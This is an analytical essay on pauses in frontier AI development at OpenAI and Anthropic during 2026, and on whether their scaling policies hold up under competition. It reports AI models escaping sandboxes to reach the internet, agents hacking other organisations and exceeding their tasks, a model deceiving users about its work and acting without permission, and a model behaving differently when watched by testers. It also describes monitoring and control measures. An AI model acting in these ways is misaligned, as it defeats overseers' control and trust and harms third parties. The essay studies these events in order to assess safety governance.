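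On 7 August, OpenAI announced another halt for a different reason. It had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet a stricter security standard. It prioritized moving safety and alignment work to more secure systems, and much of the other work was still waiting on 18 August.

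By 1 September, OpenAI had judged Astra fit for release, based partly on tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack. In these tests, a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

### The September pause

In the second week of September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its development, perhaps together with some rivals, but that others might not agree to. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports this and adds that more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies had signed July's petition for a way to slow down.

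OpenAI stopped before it had any such agreement. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the escape to 2 September, but the 11-day count makes 20 September more likely.

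The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, a Russian report, mentions another embarrassment shortly before the pause. OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks while collecting data from US government websites. They had found developers' API keys, codes that give a program access to a service, on the Department of Education's site.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut off internet access for frontier training. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but that does not rule out routes that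 take more effort.

The pause makes OpenAI's decision to restart in August look worse. OpenAI had resumed its largest RL run after tightening its network controls, and a model reached the internet 23 days later. Yudkowsky warned that when an AI set off a tripwire, developers would fix whatever had triggered it and then declare the AI back on track. OpenAI went further by also training for alignment and looking for faults that no model had yet exploited. But each time, it resumed because it had improved its safeguards, without claiming to know that its models would no longer try to get out.

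On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI but calls for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they gave the September pause as an example of a safety decision OpenAI had made at "a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

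### The model OpenAI did not release

While the September pause was still in force, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account, in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and didn't always tell users the truth about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

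Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. The next version was unexpectedly less aligned, which supports Häggström's view of pacing. Amodei could point out that OpenAI's tests caught the problem before any customer did.

OpenAI stopped only the model's release. It hoped to give the same base model more RL training and build later models from it. Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. He may well be right, since a company would withhold an assistant that lies about its work even without concerns about self-improvement.

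### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's longest delay came earlier. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Anthropic itself kept using Mythos during the delay, and in April it tested how well Mythos Preview could speed up training code.

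In late July, Anthropic reported incidents involving its own models, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then paused some training of unreleased models in its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations. It disclosed these measures only on 31 August.

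Anthropic delayed pretraining from November to January without any such trigger. Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. It also began to train sensitive models on isolated computers and to replace other companies' software with its own. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some of the lost time (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*).

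Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, in addition to delaying the full internal use of one model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him as calling the delays to internal and commercial launches "costly". Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause either began less than three weeks before he announced it or did not cover updates of that kind.

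### What the other developers did

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, while Anthropic's pretraining was on hold. According to Freedom Bunker, Google claimed that Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents, which do much of the work in AI research. Google did join OpenAI and Anthropic in planning a safety standards body, which they hoped to establish by early 2027.

Meta delayed the model that Zuckerberg mentioned in September. PYMNTS headlined its report on OpenAI's August announcement *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. xAI and the leading Chinese developers do not seem to have announced any halt by early December. They may still have stopped something, because a company can delay a model without telling anyone.

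### Before or after an incident

The table lists the main halts at OpenAI and Anthropic. It leaves out Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, which is a standing rule for future models.

| When | What the company stopped | Reason | Length | What continued | Use of AI in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–June 2026 | Anthropic: release of Mythos | Caution, by Amodei's account | About 4 months | Internal use | Continued |
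| From late July | OpenAI: frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Hugging Face attack | Different for each task | Work without these tools | Partly stopped |
| July–Aug | OpenAI: RL on models meant for release | Hugging Face attack | 2 weeks | Smaller training runs, products | No direct effect known |
| Until 28 Aug | OpenAI: largest planned RL run | Hugging Face attack, Astra's abilities | Under 6 weeks | Smaller training runs, products | No direct effect known |
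| July–Aug | Anthropic: some training, external cyber evaluations | Unauthorised actions by its models | Several weeks | Other training | Not public |
| From 7 Aug | OpenAI: Astra work below a new security standard | Astra's hacking ability | At least 11 days for many tasks | Astra work that met the standard | Probably limited for Astra |
| 20 Sept–1 Oct | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A model reached the internet | 11 days | Less capable models | Stopped for these models |
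| 28 Sept | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception, exceeding its authority | Permanent | Plans for more training of the base model | No effect known |
| Autumn | Anthropic: full internal use of one model | Precaution | Not public | Perhaps partial use | Limited for this model |
| Nov 2026–Jan 2027 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Weight security, alignment | At least 6 weeks | Smaller research projects | Continued with existing models |
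| Autumn, in force on 30 Nov | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Misuse | No end date | Research | Continued |

Five of these eleven halts followed an incident at the company concerned and six did not, but the division is rough. Three of the five were responses to the same attack, which may also have influenced Anthropic's later delays, since Amodei's September essay had cited it as a reason to slow down.

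The halts that followed incidents were generally broader. All five interrupted training or internal use of models, whereas three of the other six only held back a release. After an incident, staff know at least one thing that went wrong and can start fixing it. They are also more likely to win an argument for stopping, because a company that continues risks having to explain a second break-in.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the clearest case of a company interrupting its own development because of what a model might do. OpenAI relied on a test of hacking ability, which it could apply without a theory of Friendliness.

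### How long the halts were

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it, and OpenAI's 11 days are about an eighth. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers.

Neither company stopped all research, so they gave up less than these fractions imply. But short halts can add up, and OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days stopped RL on important models for 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, or about a third of the time.

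The longest completed delay in the table, four months for Mythos, held up sales but did not stop the self-improvement loop. Anthropic delayed sales for far longer than it paused training. A company that mainly wanted to slow the loop would do the opposite and spend more time on halts that customers don't see, such as pauses in training.

The July and August pauses are some evidence against the view that competition prevents companies from stopping. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses probably overlapped, but OpenAI disclosed its RL pause on 18 August and Anthropic waited until the end of the month. Unless they had told each other privately, each stopped without knowing that its closest rival had stopped too. They might have paused for longer if they had known, but a company can't respond to a rival's pause that is disclosed only afterwards.

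In late September, with GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 ahead, Mowshowitz proposed that Anthropic hold back new models at the level of Opus or Mythos until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another company caught up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google had begun to release its Gemini 4 models by then, which may have met his exception, so the release of Mythos 5.2 isn't clear evidence that Anthropic took advantage of OpenAI's restraint. The episode does show that a third competitor can quickly complicate an understanding between two companies.

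### What the halts cost

Experts whom Fortune consulted estimated that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for a company preparing to sell shares at a valuation above $1 trillion.

The new monitoring will probably cost more, and that expense will continue after the halt ends. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the models being monitored. During a security sprint, OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

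Delay is probably the biggest drawback of halting and the hardest to measure. Amodei thinks Anthropic gave up much of its lead by holding back Mythos, and OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" in August. Neither company seems to have published an estimate in dollars or months of progress. Outsiders also can't tell how much work staff would have finished if the company had carried on, particularly since some security repairs would have been needed anyway.

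### Anthropic's shares on 30 November

Anthropic had been a listed company for eleven days when Amodei announced the delay. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading, Reuters reported in The Straits Times, and closed 15.9% higher at $106.45, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise would help the case for pacing if investors were rewarding the company for slowing down, but the share price alone doesn't establish that they were.

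At a valuation of around $1.3 trillion, however, the day's rise was worth roughly $200 billion. A six-week delay can hardly have added that much to what investors expect Anthropic to earn. Tech Trenches points to buying by index funds as another cause. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of the essay.

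Careful investors already knew about the delay, because Anthropic had said in its S-1 of 26 October that it would put off pretraining a new model by more than a month. Amodei's proposed law was newer, and some investors may have bought shares because they expected it to restrain Anthropic's rivals, rather than because they approved of a halt.

The price had also been moving a lot for other reasons. The shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before and had recovered to about $92 by the previous close, a rise of more than 10% without any announcement of a halt. Six earlier days of trading were too few to establish how much the shares moved on an ordinary day. A better test would compare several such announcements with how other AI shares moved on the same days. For now, the reaction shows only that a company can announce a delay of this size without its share price collapsing.

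### Reasons for doubt

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pretraining delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied enough to start. Before the listing, the company described the delay to investors as a risk, and afterwards Amodei presented it to the public as a safety measure. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing the models that customers were paying for.

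The blogger nevertheless believes that Anthropic rescheduled something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The S-1 also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". This would be a strange risk to invent for prospective investors, although companies list almost every imaginable risk in such documents. An embedded evaluator with access to the old training schedule could settle the question by publishing it.

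Publicity is an even weaker explanation for most of the summer pauses. A company that stopped training to impress the public would presumably announce it at the start. OpenAI did this when it halted work on Astra, but it disclosed its two-week RL pause only afterwards, as Anthropic did with its own training pause. OpenAI also had to disclose that its agents had broken into another company, which was likely to hurt its public image.

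Security needs explain more. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model doesn't want anyone to steal the weights, and protecting them would be worth a delay even if the model were safe. OpenAI also had reason to keep its agents off other people's computers, because the organisations affected might sue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This is how Hanson hoped self-interest would work. The halts were still real, but these motives suggest that companies stop more readily for dangers that could soon damage their own business.

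OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to train less in September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that in the week news of Altman's remarks came out, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 tier because Astra was using so much computing power. A company short of computing power loses less by pausing a training run, since it can use the freed computers to serve customers. But demand for Astra can't explain the pauses in July and August, before its release. At most, the shortage reduced what OpenAI lost by pausing in September.

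The hardest objection to answer is that work continued elsewhere. In every halt, the company left some way for AI to help improve AI, whether through older models, smaller training runs or research outside the ban. Amodei acknowledges this about the pretraining delay. The halts slowed AI self-improvement where the companies saw a particular danger, but none stopped it.

### Which halts count against the old claim

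Neither company claimed to have solved Friendliness, so any of these halts could be a counterexample to the claim that designers who haven't solved it rarely hold back a self-improving AI. But a halt is strong evidence against that claim only if it slows self-improvement and is a response to what the AI might do.

OpenAI's September pause best meets both conditions. The company stopped training its most capable models and using them internally because one of them had escaped. The July restriction on models that could run code, the pause on Astra work, and Anthropic's summer training pause also count. In each case, people who couldn't guarantee their models' goals decided they had enough evidence to stop part of the work.

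Anthropic's pretraining delay is partial evidence that a developer would halt a self-improving AI. It postpones the next generation, and Anthropic gave alignment as one of its reasons, but weight security was another. The delay in the full internal use of a frontier model would be good evidence if Anthropic had explained what it feared and how much use it still allowed. The release decisions are weak evidence, even the four-month delay for Mythos, because an AI can improve itself inside the company without being released to customers. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is evidence that OpenAI will reject a bad product.

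Yudkowsky could accept all these examples and still think he was right about the halt that matters. The companies mostly responded to break-ins, escapes and hacking ability, which people can recognise without understanding an AI's goals. They restarted after repairing their defences. Neither company attributed any halt in the table to the speed of self-improvement, even though METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already passed its early warning threshold by 15 July. If a model's goals had drifted gradually, with no incident to reveal the change, the companies might not have halted.

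The word "rarely" also can't be checked, because nobody has published a list of the times when researchers wanted to stop and managers decided to continue. The eleven halts in ten months came from two companies, and several had the same cause, so the total may make halting look more common than it was. Anthropic has said that it will extend the pretraining delay if its progress on safety and security isn't satisfactory by January. If it did so because of poor alignment results, without an incident forcing it to, that would be stronger evidence against the old claim than anything either company did in 2026.

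## Whether written promises to halt survive competition

A company that waits until it has a dangerous model has to decide whether to stop while rivals and investors press it to continue. It can instead promise in advance to stop if its models reach a certain point. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the idea of such policies to 2023 and counts twelve of them. But a company can rewrite its policy, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both made some of their promises depend on what rivals do.

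### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A year later, it summed up its commitment as "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The commitment did not depend on what rivals did.

The commitment applied once a model reached certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic changed those thresholds several times before it changed the commitment itself. Originally, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. From October 2024, such a model would trigger only more testing, because Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify the stricter standard. The same revision added a threshold for AI that greatly advances AI research. In March 2025, Anthropic split this into a lower threshold for AI that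 could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for AI that could dramatically accelerate research.

Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public record of its lapses. In the first year, it finished one round of tests three days late, and the next version of the policy allowed six months between rounds instead of three. Some tests were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required, and Anthropic dropped the fixed margin because nobody could estimate it reliably. These lapses were minor and had sensible explanations, but in both cases Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rule it had broken, which would be more worrying if the rule were about halting.

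By February 2026, Anthropic's models were close to the lower threshold for AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous one, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

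### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's main reason for version 3.0 was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

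GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is a serious problem for any promise to halt if the company that made it also judges when it applies. Anthropic's later behaviour is consistent with the argument. In October 2026, when crossing the threshold no longer required a pause, the company told investors that it might cross it imminently. However, an outside judge would have removed the incentive without weakening the promise.

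Critics replied that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on rivals, it could have written that in 2023. Readers had understood the promise as unconditional, and some had presumably trusted or joined the company because of it. The competition Anthropic described in 2026 was also foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to halt is most useful when there is such competition. Anthropic could answer that keeping a promise is wrong if it makes a catastrophe more likely, but it would then need to show that its own halt would do so.

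Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, two of these commitments can require a delay, and both apply only to models past the threshold for automated AI research.

The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. Anthropic promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make such an argument. Anthropic would then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it had done so.

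Neither commitment covers the case where a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to continue is greatest. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. If it decided to continue because its models added little to the danger from everyone else's, it would have to publish that reasoning and describe what it had done to encourage regulation. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, would both have to approve.

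Anthropic was probably in this position in late 2026, free to cross the threshold without breaking a promise to delay. It was close to the threshold and might already have crossed it, but OpenAI and Google were no more than a few months behind, so it could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would follow soon. It postponed its next pretraining run anyway, which shows that a company can halt without having promised to.

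### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds, called High and Critical, for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking and AI self-improvement. In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause about rivals, writing in its announcement that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this statement, and 80,000 Hours paraphrases it as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well."

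OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a rival only under certain conditions. The company must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it, and remain more protective than the rival. If every company followed the same clause, none could be the first to lower its safeguards. However, a single company without such a rule could still lead the others to lower theirs to just above its own level.

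The condition about overall risk works better for some dangers than for others. If a rival's model will help anyone make a biological weapon, OpenAI protects few people by refusing to give the same help, because a terrorist can use the rival's model. But a rival's uncontrolled AI does not make OpenAI's any safer. If the two companies' self-improving AIs each have an independent 10% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%. The clause still covers self-improvement as well as weapons. Anthropic's argument that its models may add little to the total risk has the same weakness.

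### The thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed if the rate of progress doubled, which METR looked for, or if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. If progress normally multiplied capability by 9 each year, doubling the rate would multiply it by about 81.

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since version 3.0. In April it clarified that it meant the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. After the July change, AI could take over most of the research without crossing the threshold by this route. But the change gives Anthropic no obvious way around METR's findings, because METR measured an increase in the overall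 rate of progress.

Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to halt. Its policy calls for systematic tests of its models' alignment and an outside review of its risk report, in addition to the security and monitoring it already plans. Anthropic recommends that any developer at this level be able to make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals, but says it can't guarantee that it will meet that standard itself.

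OpenAI commits to a stronger response, but at a later stage. A model reaches the High level of self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At that level, OpenAI only has to tighten security. A model reaches the Critical level if it is an AI research scientist better than any human, or if it produces a generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI then has to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

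This is the clearest promise in either policy to stop a self-improving AI. But the second test would trigger a halt late. Three months at five times the 2024 rate equals 15 months of progress at that rate, so a company that waited for this sign would have a far more capable AI by the time it halted. OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator and would presumably try to act on the first test instead. The wording also leaves open how long a halt would last. Before resuming, OpenAI must write down the safeguards it needs, and these must reduce the risk sufficiently during development, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

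The framework has the same halt clause for hacking, which was tested on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI halted only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not yet made a final determination that the model was at the Critical level. A reader of the 2025 text might have expected all development of the model to stop, but OpenAI could reply that it was specifying and applying the safeguards the clause required.

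Eleven days later OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing the thresholds at the time. A revision was expected, since OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI does not seem to have published the revision by early December, and the halt clause for self-improvement could still change before anything triggers it.

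Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a similar policy called the Frontier Safety Framework. Its February 2025 version already warned that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The September 2025 version sets thresholds for AI that speeds up or automates AI research, and calls for a review of the case for safety before Google uses such a model widely inside the company. By the end of February 2026, all three companies had made some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals did.

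### When nobody can see what a rival is doing

A promise that depends on rivals can keep all of them restrained. Suppose that two companies each promise to hold back for as long as they are at least 90% sure the other is doing so. Both are holding back, and each is 95% sure of the other. Then one of them releases a surprisingly good model. A company that was holding back would do this 10% of the time, and one that was secretly racing would do it 60% of the time. The other company's confidence falls to

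0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.6) = 76%

which is too low, so it resumes. The first company sees this and resumes as well. Both are now racing, although neither cheated. If an inspector had confirmed that the first company was still holding back, both promises would have survived.

Promises to halt are harder to sustain when more companies are involved. With five companies, each has to be sure that the other four will keep their promises. If it is 95% sure of each one independently, it is only 81% sure of all four. The promises would then lapse before any company had done anything unexpected.

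The outcome also depends on what a company must do when it is unsure about its competitors. OpenAI's requirements stay in force unless it can confirm that a rival has dropped its safeguards. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only if it has good evidence about its competitors, so it is free to continue when it is unsure. Anthropic also needs clear evidence that it is ahead before it is obliged to wait, but the obligation ends once it stops believing it is ahead. The promise would be stronger if believing it was ahead were enough to oblige Anthropic to wait, and it needed clear evidence that it had lost its lead before it could continue.

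### Safety cases, evaluators and the accord

In autumn 2026 the companies turned to newer ways of binding themselves. On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for making a safety case before it trains a frontier model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. Engineers have long written safety cases in industries where failures can kill people.

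For example, suppose OpenAI claims that a model can do no serious harm during training. It might argue that the model has no route to the internet, that monitors would catch an attempt to find one, and that the model shows no inclination to try. Each argument needs its own evidence. The escape on 20 September would have refuted the first, and OpenAI would then have had to decide whether the other two were strong enough to continue training.

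A safety case reverses the usual burden of proof, because a lack of evidence counts against going ahead. That would answer much of the old worry about designers who have no theory of Friendliness and so see no reason to stop. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged it couldn't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They don't cover internal use, when a model would help build its successor.

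In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. It also built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT Home, a Chinese news site, but someone at OpenAI still has to give that order.

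The Associated Press reported that the White House accord of 29 September commits its signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

| | Who decides | Who checks | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Outside reviewers in some cases, and an annual review of procedure | None in the policy |
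| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | A committee of the board | None in the framework |
| OpenAI's safety cases | The research lead, head of safety and chief scientist | Mainly OpenAI's own staff | None announced |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | The evaluators, as far as the company gives them access | A critical report |
| White House accord | Each company | An external auditor | None in law |

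In every row, the company itself makes the decision. A check by outsiders helps only if a bad result has consequences, and so far nothing requires any. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The safety testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it.

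Anthropic's promises require evidence about how close competitors are and how careful they have been, but companies have good reason not to show one another their unreleased models. Unlike the other devices, evaluators embedded in several companies could still confirm that each was holding back without revealing how its models worked. They would be the inspector in the example of the two companies. Mowshowitz thinks companies have not given evaluators full access partly because they want to protect their intellectual property, and an evaluator who moved between rivals would make them even more nervous.

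The law could make it expensive to break a promise, but so far it covers only part of what matters. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new rules in California and the EU. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal models only when they might get around human oversight. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic likewise wrote one document for the Californian law and kept its own policy alongside it. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so investors may also be able to sue if it misleads them about its policy. But they could not sue over a failure to halt, and they would lose money from a halt.

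OpenAI seems willing to accept some outside constraints. In September it wrote that "we should not pursue" fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It also proposed international standards, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that these would not automatically require a developer to get a licence or approval before releasing a model.

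That month Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party had approved its safeguards. His lawyers argued that OpenAI had asked the government "to tie them to the mast", as Ulysses had his crew do before he heard the Sirens. The company replied that it was open to working with states on rules for the whole industry, not just one company. Mowshowitz liked this answer because companies can slow down together without worrying about competition law if a law or a lawsuit requires them to.

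### How to tell whether a promise changed a decision

A company that halts after promising to halt might have done so anyway. To find out, someone would need to know what the company had planned before the promise applied. The best evidence would be an old training schedule and the minutes of a meeting in which managers wanted to continue, found that the promise didn't allow it, and stopped. An embedded evaluator could publish both. The evidence would be stronger if the model was ready to sell and a rival that had made no such promise went ahead with a similar model.

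OpenAI's treatment of Astra comes closest so far. The company had defined the Critical level for hacking 16 months earlier. When it decided that Astra might have reached that level, it began to monitor every use of the model with tools, which it had previously required only for training and tests. The written threshold led directly to this new precaution. However, OpenAI was already tightening its security because of the attack on Hugging Face, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the pause on Astra was due to the framework.

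The clearest evidence against a promise would be a company moving a threshold just as its models reached it. Anthropic's rewrite in February looks somewhat like this, since it came two weeks after the company admitted it was struggling to rule out having reached the old threshold. But a rewrite of that size must have taken longer than two weeks, and Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 was still below that threshold. Dated drafts of version 3.0 would help settle whether the approaching threshold prompted the change.

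A promise can also work without causing a halt, if it leads the company to prepare early enough that it doesn't have to stop. Anthropic counts this among the successes of its policy, and by April 2026 it had launched the ambitious security projects it had set as a goal in February. Spending records could show whether such work sped up as a threshold approached, but not what Anthropic would do if it reached the threshold with the work unfinished and a competitor a month behind.
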